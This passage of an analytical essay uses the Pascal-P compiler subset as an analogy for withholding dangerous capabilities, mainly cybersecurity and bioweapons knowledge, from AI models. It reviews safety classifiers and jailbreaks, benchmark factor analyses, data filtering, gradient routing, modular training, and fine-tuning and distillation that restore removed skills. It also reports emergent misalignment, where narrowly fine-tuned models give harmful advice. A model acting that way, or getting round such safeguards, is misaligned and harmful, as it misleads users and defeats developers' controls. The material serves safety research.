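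Pascal-P's checks also had a few gaps, but anyone could find them by comparing the compiler with the interpreter, then correct them. With Fable 5, people can disagree about whether the classifier made a mistake.

### What an inexact boundary can still do

An inexact boundary can still reduce harm. An attacker who has to try for weeks to get a useful answer may give up or attract attention. One critic quoted by SC Media called Fable 5's safeguards "speed bumps rather than barricades" and doubted that they would stop attackers with time, resources and motivation. Anthropic also expects some jailbreaks to succeed, and its stated aim is to slow them down. The disagreement is mostly about how many serious attackers the delay will stop. Testing cannot settle that, because nobody knows how many would have attacked without the safeguards.

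Anthropic can also correct a badly drawn boundary, because it runs the classifiers on systems it controls and can replace them for every user at once. In June it responded to the Amazon report with a new classifier in less than three weeks, and it later relaxed blocks that proved too broad. Wirth's group could not change copies of Pascal-P that were already in use.

This flexibility makes the service less predictable for users. A Pascal program that compiled one month would still compile the next on the same compiler, but a debugging request that Fable 5 answered in early June might have triggered the new classifier in July. Central control also means that everyone can lose access at once. The June order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to cut off its American users as well, including the Glasswing partners who were using Mythos 5 to repair critical software. The first of them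 to regain access waited two weeks.

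## Why AI capabilities are hard to separate

Anthropic's classifiers leave the blocked skills in the model. A developer could instead try to leave the skills out, as Wirth's group left dispose and round out of Pascal-P. Whether this would work for an AI model depends on how independent its capabilities are of one another.

A capability is separable if a developer can remove it, or leave it unbuilt, without much loss of other capabilities. To show this, scores on tests of the unwanted capability have to fall a long way while scores on everything else stay about the same. The fall proves little on its own, because a developer can always achieve it by releasing a much weaker model.

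By this definition, the round function was separable in Pascal, but records were not. Researchers who study AI models have no source code to check for such dependencies, so they must infer them from test scores and experiments.

### One factor behind many tests

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single general intelligence to explain this. Researchers now apply similar methods to AI models. They tabulate each model's score on each test, then calculate how strongly each pair of tests is correlated. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If that sum accounts for most of the variation, researchers call it a general factor. Factor analysis, a related method, uses only the variation that the tests share.

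Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analyzed the scores of 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. After rescaling so that each test contributed equally to the total variation, the general factor accounted for 90 percent of it. If the tests had been unrelated and the sample of models large, the factor would have accounted for only about 20 percent.

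Other researchers used broader collections of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) uses ten tests that developers commonly quote. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) uses 163 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, programming and business. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers six kinds of creative work, where one might expect models' strengths to vary more. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses the tests behind Epoch's capabilities index.

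| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Variation explained by the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | Factor analysis | 81.5% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | Factor analysis | Almost 70% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Tests created since 2023 | Principal components | About half |

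In tests of people, according to Krakauer, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent.

Epoch AI also compared tests in pairs, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order. The median correlation was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as its rank on another coding test.

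### What makes the factor look larger

The result depends on which tests researchers choose. *CogBattery* (2026) gives language models tasks from psychology, including memory tests. Its general factor accounts for only 39 percent of the variation, and its analysis supports two dimensions instead of one.

The choice of models also affects the correlations between tests. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and late models good at everything, which raises all the correlations. On a set of four tests, the general factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models released in the year to March 2024, but 64 percent among four models released since September 2024. Four models are too few to establish a decline, but the figures suggest that the factor is weaker among models of the same generation.

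Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analyzed results from a public ranking of open-weight models and concluded that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for size. The factor disappeared under a method that accounted for size separately. In *CogBattery*, too, the general factor correlated at about 0.8 with the logarithm of the number of weights.

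Larger and later models are better at nearly everything, partly because their developers spent more on all of it. That is enough to produce a strong general factor, even if skill in chemistry contributes nothing to skill in programming.

### What the second dimension shows

Besides the general factor, Epoch AI found one borderline significant component. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, which take many steps with little supervision, but poor at interpreting images and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". It seems to reflect Anthropic's decision to concentrate on agentic coding.

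Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on every task, and developers can only raise or lower that ability as a whole. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want models that can do everything, so developers pay to improve each one. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds, but removing a dangerous skill would be nearly hopeless in the deep world and fairly easy in the contingent one.

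Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because a company's priorities could not produce a distinct profile if there were only one ability to improve. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence, although they might spend as much even if that training also helped with other tasks.

Researchers disagree on how many dimensions AI capabilities have. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, which found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modeling, with another study from the same year that found only a general factor.

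Krumdick and colleagues tested how well a few answers could predict a model's other scores. Their method described each model by a general ability and several narrower ones. After seeing a new model's answers to 16 carefully chosen questions, it predicted the model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. Such accurate predictions from so few questions suggest that models' abilities have a lot in common. But the method also did better than one that used a single ability, so the narrower abilities added information.

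### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model's score on cybersecurity tests depends on its general ability and on a part specific to cybersecurity:

cyber score = 0.9 × general ability + 0.44 × specific part

All three quantities are in standard deviations from the average model, which scores 0. The general and specific parts are uncorrelated, so their shares of the variation are the squares of their weights, about 81 percent and 19 percent.

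A model with a general ability of 2 and a specific part of 1 has a cyber score of 0.9 × 2 + 0.44 × 1 = 2.24. If its developer removes only the specific part, the score falls to 1.8. If scores are normally distributed, the model was better at cybersecurity than about 99 percent of models and is still better than about 96 percent.

To bring the score to 0 without changing general ability, the developer would have to lower the specific part to about −4.1, far below its value in almost any real model. The developer could instead reduce general ability to 0 as well, but that would make the model average at programming, mathematics and everything else that depends on general ability.

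Statisticians call this arrangement a bifactor model. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes how to fit one to AI test results, but cautions that real capabilities are probably correlated in ways the model does not allow.

### Why correlation is not enough

The example treats general ability as a component inside the model. Factor analysis describes differences between models, so it cannot establish that such a component exists. Krakauer distinguishes a general factor that summarizes test results from one that causes them, and a high percentage in the table above supports only the first.

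Someone could have done the same analysis on Pascal compilers in 1976, scoring each one on its handling of files, real numbers, procedures and error messages. Compilers from groups with more time and money would probably have scored higher on everything, producing a strong general factor. But a programmer could have deleted the code for real numbers from any of these compilers without harming its handling of files. The Budapest group left real numbers out of its first compiler, and the rest worked.

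A weak correlation does not prove that skills are separable either. If every model in a study reads English equally well, that ability contributes nothing to the variation between them, but removing it would ruin their performance on nearly every test. To find out whether a skill is separable, researchers have to change that skill in a model and see what else changes.

### Where Mythos Preview's cyber skill came from

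When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described the model's cybersecurity skill as "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills" and reported that the model had the highest scores yet on a variety of coding tests (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic also said that it had not explicitly trained the model for cybersecurity, and that the improvements that helped it repair vulnerabilities also helped it exploit them.

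This is plausible because fixing a flaw and exploiting it begin in the same way. Suppose a program copies a user's text into a fixed space in memory without checking the length. To repair the program, a programmer has to notice the missing check and understand what happens if the text is too long. An attacker has to do the same before working out what text to send. A model that could not follow this reasoning would be worse at finding bugs as well as at attacking programs.

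The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests another explanation, that Anthropic had for the first time made serious use of reinforcement learning on cyberattacks, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Cyberattacks suit this method because a program can check automatically whether an attack has worked. If this explanation is right, a developer could keep much of the skill out of a model by omitting that training. But the post presents the idea as a suspicion and is not based on inside information, whereas Anthropic knows how it trained the model.

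Epoch AI's later analysis, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests and puts Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It compares the model's cybersecurity scores with those of earlier models, not with the model's general ability, so the lead could have come from special training or from a jump in coding skill.

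The analysis does show that cybersecurity is more than one skill. Most of the tests measured exploit writing, where Mythos Preview had clearly improved. Its advantage in finding vulnerabilities was less certain, because earlier models were already good at that and Project Glasswing had paid for much extra searching. In curl, a data-transfer library that people had already checked heavily with other tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability. A developer might therefore find it easier to hold back exploit writing than all of cybersecurity, although both depend on understanding code.

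About a week after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and disclosed that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. Opus 4.7 was still better at software engineering than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Its cyber capabilities were weaker than those of Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so this comparison does not show how much the experiment reduced them.

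### Transfer between coding and mathematics

Researchers call it transfer when training in one subject improves a model's performance in another. The more transfer there is, the harder it is to leave a skill out, since a model may acquire it from training meant for something else. The most direct test would be to train two models the same way, except for giving one extra programming practice, and compare their mathematics scores. Comparisons between commercial models are less conclusive because their developers change many things at once.

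Claude is still a useful case because Anthropic has put so much effort into coding. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how to compare a model's ability in one subject with its ability overall. Epoch AI's index predicts each test score with this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* determines how steeply scores rise with capability. For a mathematics rating, Epoch AI keeps *D* and *a* fixed and recalculates *C* from the mathematics tests alone. A model with a mathematics rating of 160 and an overall rating of 155 is as good at mathematics as one would expect from a model rated 160 overall.

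Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that, by this measure, most generations of Claude have been better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their overall ratings would suggest. Anthropic's work on coding evidently did not bring an equal gain in mathematics. The gap may be narrowing, since the mathematics ratings of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their overall ratings. Either transfer or more training in mathematics could explain this.

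Coding has more in common with cybersecurity than with mathematics, so transfer between coding and cybersecurity is probably stronger. Whether AI capabilities can be separated may therefore depend on which two skills a developer wants to separate.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning experiments provide more direct evidence that a narrow change can have wide effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when its behavior conflicts with what its developers or users want, for example when it gives harmful advice.

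*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which researchers fine-tuned the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. None of the model's answers on their test were misaligned before fine-tuning, but 40.7 percent were afterward. Its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent.

The researchers then tried to undo the damage by steering, which meant pushing the model's internal activity, while it produced an answer, in a direction they had associated with honesty in the original model. Depending on the method, this raised the honesty score to 74.6 or 79.4 percent, well above its original level, but more than 20 percent of answers on the other test were still misaligned. Honesty was therefore partly separable from the rest of the model's good behavior.

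In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated why such changes spread. They measured how fine-tuning changed a model's internal activity on prompts like those in the training data and on unrelated test prompts. The two sets of changes overlapped moderately or strongly, which suggests that the model used some of the same internal mechanisms for both. The team also varied the training schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task to try to find a version that learned the task without becoming broadly misaligned. None of the strong runs did better on broad alignment while learning the task equally well.

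These experiments concern a model's behavior rather than its capabilities, and they add something to the model rather than take something away. They therefore do not show that removing a model's skill at writing exploits would make it worse at programming. They do show that a developer who changes a model for one purpose has to test it on many others, including some that seem unrelated. A programmer who removed round from a Pascal compiler had no reason to check unrelated parts of the compiler, such as its error messages.

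Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that the misalignment varied considerably from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could partly predict where it would appear. If researchers could make such predictions reliably, they would know which side effects to test for first.

### Uneven abilities

Models are often excellent at one task and poor at a closely related one, which could not happen if all their skills came from one underlying ability. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models with puzzles that psychologists use on people, in text and in pictures, and the models generally did better with text. In a task that involved searching boxes for hidden tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.989 out of 1 when text accompanied the pictures and 0.631 with pictures alone, even though the pictures contained all the information it needed.

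Their results also contain an exception to the general factor. Models' scores on picture puzzles that test abstract reasoning had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on standard tests. With so few models, this could easily be a coincidence. When the researchers combined all their puzzles into one score, its correlation with the standard tests was 0.86.

Mythos Preview's capabilities may also have been uneven. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about general AI, argued that it was no better at biology than Anthropic's previous model and was "tuned to particular things" (quoted by thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*). If so, a developer can greatly increase one dangerous capability without increasing another. That would make it easier to avoid building a skill, but it would not mean that a developer could remove one the model already had.

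### Facts and skills

Some dangerous tasks depend more on rare facts than on general skill. An attacker might need to know an unusual laboratory condition that only a few papers report. A model that wasn't trained on those papers may be unable to work out the condition, however well it reasons. Leaving such a fact out of the training data should have little effect on the model's other abilities, because few other tasks need it. Similarly, a designer could have dropped the sine function from Pascal-P without affecting programs that didn't use trigonometry.

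Finding software vulnerabilities relies on skills that programmers use every day, such as following a value through a program and noticing an unchecked assumption. Data filtering therefore probably has a better chance of removing certain biological knowledge than of removing cybersecurity skill.

Krakauer's data offers limited support for this distinction. Scores on a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge had a correlation of only 0.04, although all the tests in the main analysis were strongly correlated. Among the newest models, the second component also appeared to separate tests that reward a long search for an answer from those that reward broad recall. Both results come from very few models, and the knowledge tests cover academic subjects rather than the rare facts that matter for weapons.

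Many tasks need both facts and skill. Someone trying to grow a dangerous pathogen needs specific information, but also has to recognize why an experiment failed and decide what to try next. A model without the information could still help with the troubleshooting, because the same reasoning applies to harmless experiments. It might also infer a missing fact from related ones, or find it on the internet if it has a search tool. A user may also be able to combine answers to several permitted questions to do something the developer meant to block.

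## Training AI models that lack a chosen capability

A Pascal-P compiler contained no code for procedures as parameters, so no program could use that feature, however cleverly it was written. Developers have two main ways to build an AI model that lacks a capability in the same sense. They can keep the capability out of the weights during training, or confine it to certain weights and delete those weights afterward. Researchers have tested both, mostly on small models and mostly with knowledge of biology or medicine.

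Developers can also train a finished model further to make it lose a capability, which researchers call unlearning. This takes little compute, but it tends to suppress the capability without removing it from the weights, and a small amount of fine-tuning afterward usually restores it.

### Filtering documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. One was trained on unfiltered data, and others on data without documents relevant to biological weapons. Each had the same design and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so differences between them mostly reflect the filtering.

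The filter first searched each document for terms such as "pathogen", using a blocklist that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 percent of the main training data contained too few of these terms to need further checks. A classifier then scored the remaining documents, and the filter removed those that scored above a threshold. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computation as training, and the whole filter took about a day and a half to run on 80 Nvidia H100 processors.

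The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For the first 500 billion tokens, they dropped every document the blocklist flagged, about 8 percent of the total. They used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens of one model, where it reduced the share of documents removed from about 9 to 5 percent.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and the history of bioweapons. The answers are fairly harmless, but people who know them probably know more dangerous things too. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, they scored each answer separately so that a model could not compare the choices.

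The unfiltered model scored just over 50 percent on the standard test. On the version that did not show the answer choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, on about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards added after training had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one such safeguard but did not affect the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

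O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps very many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run it could run it longer at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing time, since creating the WMDP tests and data sets cost more than $200,000.

### Supplying the missing facts

Filtering gave much less protection when the researchers put the missing facts in the prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the filtered models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because they could still read and apply facts they had not learned. Pumplin had dealt with the missing function `round` in much the same way, by adding a definition to each program that needed it.

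A model with a search tool could therefore find at least some of what a filter had removed. The danger depends on how easy the information is to find, and a person who can find it without the model may gain little from its help. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous subjects. It made the models worse at using the abstracts, but none of the tested defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied facts.

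The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. They suspect that even false text about biology gave the models enough exposure to the subject to improve their guesses.

### Filtering by AI companies

Anthropic found a smaller effect in its own experiment. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The model's score on hazardous multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where random guessing would score 25 percent. Filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

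The team's choice of filter shows how hard it is to know in advance which documents matter. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents took too much compute to run on all the training data, so the team used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained without any filtering, and filtering with the smaller classifier alone was more effective.

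OpenAI filtered the training data of its open-weight model gpt-oss, especially to remove hazardous knowledge of biology, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). With up to 120 billion weights, gpt-oss is far larger than the models in the public experiments. But O'Brien and colleagues note that developers who mention such filtering have not said precisely what they removed or how they judged the result. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that public research of this kind is rare because it is expensive and slow.

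### Filtering individual words

Filtering training data by whole documents is imprecise. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English pages, but some contained a few words of French, and the model learned basic French from them. Removing every page with a French phrase would also have removed a lot of English text.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small for a useful test of dangerous capabilities, so Rathi and Radford tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology. A classifier scored each token in context, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the training text, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced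 them.

Token filtering had a larger effect than removing whole documents. At 1.8 billion weights, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For the model trained with whole documents removed, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Models trained with either kind of filtering scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one filtered model, asked about bone cysts, described them as "a type of bacteria". Token filtering made the model slightly worse at biology but no worse at subjects further from medicine.

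The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a handful given in a prompt.

They also call filtering "a blunt instrument". Their classifier detects text about medicine, whereas a developer wants to remove the text that makes a model better at medicine. The two overlap heavily for factual knowledge, but probably much less for a skill such as finding software flaws.

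### Storing a subject in removable weights

Filtering produces one model without the capability. If vetted users need it, the developer has to train a second model, which is very expensive for models as large as the best current systems. Localization avoids the second training run by training one model in which a known group of weights holds the knowledge of the chosen subject. The developer can keep one complete copy and delete those weights from another.

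The idea comes from *Gradient Routing* (2024). For each piece of training text, the training program calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change every weight to reduce the model's error. Gradient routing multiplies some of these changes by zero, so that text on a chosen subject affects only a chosen part of the model.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that reserves a few weights in every layer for the unwanted subject. The training program follows a different rule for each kind of text:

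| Training text | Weights the model uses | Weights the program changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the unwanted subject | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labeled as other subjects | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

The second rule teaches the model to manage without the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero.

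The researchers tested this on a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. They tried to remove knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text, and reserved at most about 3 percent of the components in each layer for it. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also lacked articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

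Localization gave the best trade-off. Among models equally good at other subjects, the one with localized biology was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than the strictly filtered model, which had never seen those articles. But it needed about 5 or 6 percent more computation than ordinary training to reach the same level on general subjects.

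It resisted fine-tuning about as well as the filtered models:

| Method | Fine-tuning steps until biology returned to the ordinary model's level |
|---|---|
| Unlearning | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Filtering out biology and related articles | 350 |
| Localization | 350 |

Localization also tolerates labeling mistakes better than filtering does. In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the ability to use Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1 percent of the unlabeled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model, while a filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training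 data.

The likely reason is that the model learns Spanish in the reserved weights early in training, from the labeled text. Those weights then contribute most to its predictions on unlabeled Spanish too, so training mostly changes them. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but all of these are tiny by current standards. The researchers also expect a localized model to use facts from the prompt, as filtered models do.

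### Adding modules to a core

*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a language model that starts with a part trained on public text. Organizations with their own data each train an additional part, called an expert, without sharing that data, and the developers combine the parts without training them together. Whoever runs the model can include or leave out any expert. The largest version has 37 billion weights, 20 billion of them active at a time. Adding the organizations' experts to the public part improved results by an average of 41 percent across 31 tasks.

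This design is the closest of these to Pascal-P, whose recipients also added features to a working core. But the design's purpose is to let data owners control how their data is used. Leaving out a hospital's expert removes what the model learned from that hospital's records, but the public part may have learned much of the same medicine from the web.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) designed their modules to restrict capabilities. Their main model has a core of 800 million weights and four modules of about 49 million each, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They trained the core mostly on web pages, general scientific papers and code in other languages.

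When the training text is about virology, the core and the virology module run together. The program always changes the module's weights but changes the core's only half the time. This lets the core benefit from some of the virology text while most of the specialized knowledge goes into the module. On general text, a randomly chosen module sometimes runs alongside the core, so that the core learns to work with or without modules. An operator who later wants to withhold virology knowledge switches off the virology module.

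This method takes about as much computation as training one ordinary model. Filtering would require five training runs to produce a general model and four specialized ones. The four modules can also run in any of 16 combinations, and switching on all of them did not make the model worse at any subject.

The researchers compared each model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. They used a ratio that equals 1 if both predict text on a subject equally well, and 0.6 if the model does only as well as the ordinary one did after 60 percent of its training. In one experiment they labeled only half the training data. With all the modules off, a model with 400 million weights had a ratio of 0.60 on the restricted subjects and 0.96 on general text. Filtering with the same labels gave 0.85 and 0.99.

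A ratio of 0.60 is far from indicating complete ignorance. The general text also contains much of what helps a model predict a virology paper, such as grammar and the usual form of a scientific article. The ratio is not directly comparable with Rathi and Radford's factor of 7,000, because they compared models of different sizes, while Roland and colleagues compared stages of a single training run.

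The separation improved as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The researchers suggest that small models learn mostly general language from any text, while larger ones learn more subject-specific material that they cannot pick up elsewhere. They trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes. Their fine-tuning test was also much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, using about half a million tokens per subject instead of 300 million.

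### Which capabilities researchers have removed

| Experiment | Subject | Largest model, in weights | Result without the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion | Chance level on one version of the test |
| Roland and colleagues | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | 5 billion | Worse prediction of text on the subject |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | Around chance on two sets of exam questions |
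| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 254 million | Worse prediction of text on the subject |
| Chen and colleagues | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Not published | A third less advantage over guessing |

None of these experiments removed a general skill such as coding. The Lisp module comes closest, but the core had trained on many other programming languages, so switching the module off made the model worse at Lisp without removing its general ability to program. This resembles leaving a rarely used feature out of Pascal.

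The cybersecurity result is also narrow. The researchers trained the module on academic papers about security, networks and operating systems, and measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could find a flaw in a program. They acknowledge that when a restricted capability overlaps heavily with a desired one, no method may be able to separate them cleanly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as open questions whether filtering can limit offensive hacking, given how closely it is tied to defensive work, and whether dangerous capabilities could emerge from data that a filter has approved as harmless.

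Filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. O'Brien and colleagues noticed the same difference when they compared their results with attempts to filter out toxic text, which sometimes left models easier to manipulate. They suggest that a model needs precise facts from a small number of documents to answer questions about a pathogen, but no special facts to be abusive.

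A model may learn some skills through reinforcement learning rather than from documents. Filtering its training documents would not stop it from learning to write exploits this way. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) adapts localization to reinforcement learning. The method adds two sets of weights to the model, one of them reserved for unwanted behavior. When the training system detects such behavior, it changes only the reserved set and doubles the change to keep the overall effect of training the same. A developer could perhaps use this method to isolate exploit writing, but would have to recognize it each time it occurred in training.

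### Cybersecurity in Claude Opus

The best evidence about a general skill in a large model comes from Anthropic's commercial releases, although they are not controlled experiments. For Claude Opus 4.7, the company tried to reduce cybersecurity skill during training. Based on the model's system card, thezvi concluded in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that it was about as good at cybersecurity as Opus 4.6 but more capable overall. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that the score on one document-reasoning test rose from 57.1 to 80.6 percent.

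Anthropic may therefore have kept one skill roughly constant while others improved. If the training caused this, it is an achievement, but much less than removing the skill.

For the next two versions, Anthropic avoided training on cybersecurity tasks altogether. Opus 4.8 was still somewhat better than its predecessor on most of the company's cybersecurity tests. In a passage Willison quoted, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5, released in July, had "improved substantially on these tasks as a result of becoming more generally capable".

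The improvement was uneven. Quartz (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on open-source software, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5. But it turned them into working exploits in only 4 challenges, while Mythos 5 did so in 13. General weakness is unlikely to explain this gap, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes the model as the best yet on some tests of coding and office work.

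Leaving out the training may thus have limited exploit writing, while the skill of finding vulnerabilities came with general ability. The first point is uncertain because, by Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview was very good at writing exploits without explicit training in cybersecurity. The second is a more serious problem for anyone hoping to build a true subset, because improving a model's general ability can also add the skill that was left out, whereas improving how a Pascal compiler handles loops does not add the function round.

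Besides leaving some training out of Opus 5, Anthropic added safeguards that, according to SecurityWeek, block penetration testing, exploit writing and searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs.

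## Who can restore what was held back

Anthropic left cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5, but the model still gained much of the skill as it became more capable. Outsiders may also restore what a developer has held back. Wirth's group hoped the recipients of Pascal-P would do this and sent them what they needed.

### Why self-sufficiency defeats withholding

The Pascal-P subset was large enough to write a compiler in, the kit contained the compiler's source code, and Jensen and Wirth's manual described the full language. A programmer who wanted procedures as parameters could look up how they should work, write the code within the subset and compile it with the compiler already on the machine, without asking or telling anyone in Zurich.

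This suited a group that wanted to distribute something small and let others finish it, but it would defeat the purpose of a release meant to withhold something. If recipients can build the missing part from what they already have, the originator has only delayed them by the time it takes to build it.

Many recipients of Pascal-P never filled the gaps, but they had little use for the missing features, so their example is weak evidence that withholding can succeed with a self-sufficient system. Someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack has a stronger motive to restore what was held back. Only one such person has to succeed if they pass the result on, as the Hamburg group did with its compiler.

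A Pascal subset too small to express its own compiler would have slowed recipients but not stopped them, because they could have written the compiler in another language. Bruce Foulkes at Manitoba wrote a Pascal compiler from scratch. A developer who withholds a capability can therefore hope only to make restoring it so much work that few outsiders finish.

### Extending an open-weight model

An AI model's weights are more like the Pascal compiler's P-code than its source code. People who download the weights can run the model, but they usually lack the training data and could not afford to repeat the training. They can still fine-tune the model, connect it to a search engine or other tools, give it files for keeping notes, or attach more trained parts.

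Such additions can help a great deal. The experts that organizations added to FlexOlmo's public core in 2025 improved its results by 41 percent on average. When Anthropic had its models play the card game Slay the Spire with and without note files that persisted between sessions, the files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's. Both are hosted models, but anyone can add the same kind of storage to a downloaded one. If stronger models generally gain more from additions, tests of a model without any additions will underestimate the strongest models most.

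Tools cannot make up for every weakness, though. Earlier Claude models struggled with Pokémon FireRed even with extra software to help them, while Fable 5 finished the game using only images of the screen.

An open-weight developer also has to consider tools that do not exist yet. Moore extended P4 to full Pascal in 2009, 33 years after P4's release, when memory was no longer scarce. According to his history *Pascal-P*, a 2023 version added objects, modules and parallel programming, with source code written only in standard Pascal. Data filtering can make a model resist fine-tuning for longer, but people who have the weights can keep trying as computing gets cheaper and methods improve.

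### Copying a hosted model

Users of a hosted model never receive its weights, but they can copy some of its abilities by training another model on its answers to a large number of requests, a method called distillation. They need a model to start from and the compute to train it. The process is rather like building a Pascal compiler by studying what an existing one does with thousands of programs. The new model learns, imperfectly, only what shows in the answers.

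When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed that it had already found large-scale attempts to distill Claude and train competing models in "authoritarian countries". In the announcement, it named no companies and did not say how good the copies were. Its main countermeasure is the fallback to a weaker model, so a copier who triggers the classifier learns from that model instead. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including requests that arrive through other companies' services. This probably helps, because a single distillation request can look ordinary and the pattern emerges only over many of them.

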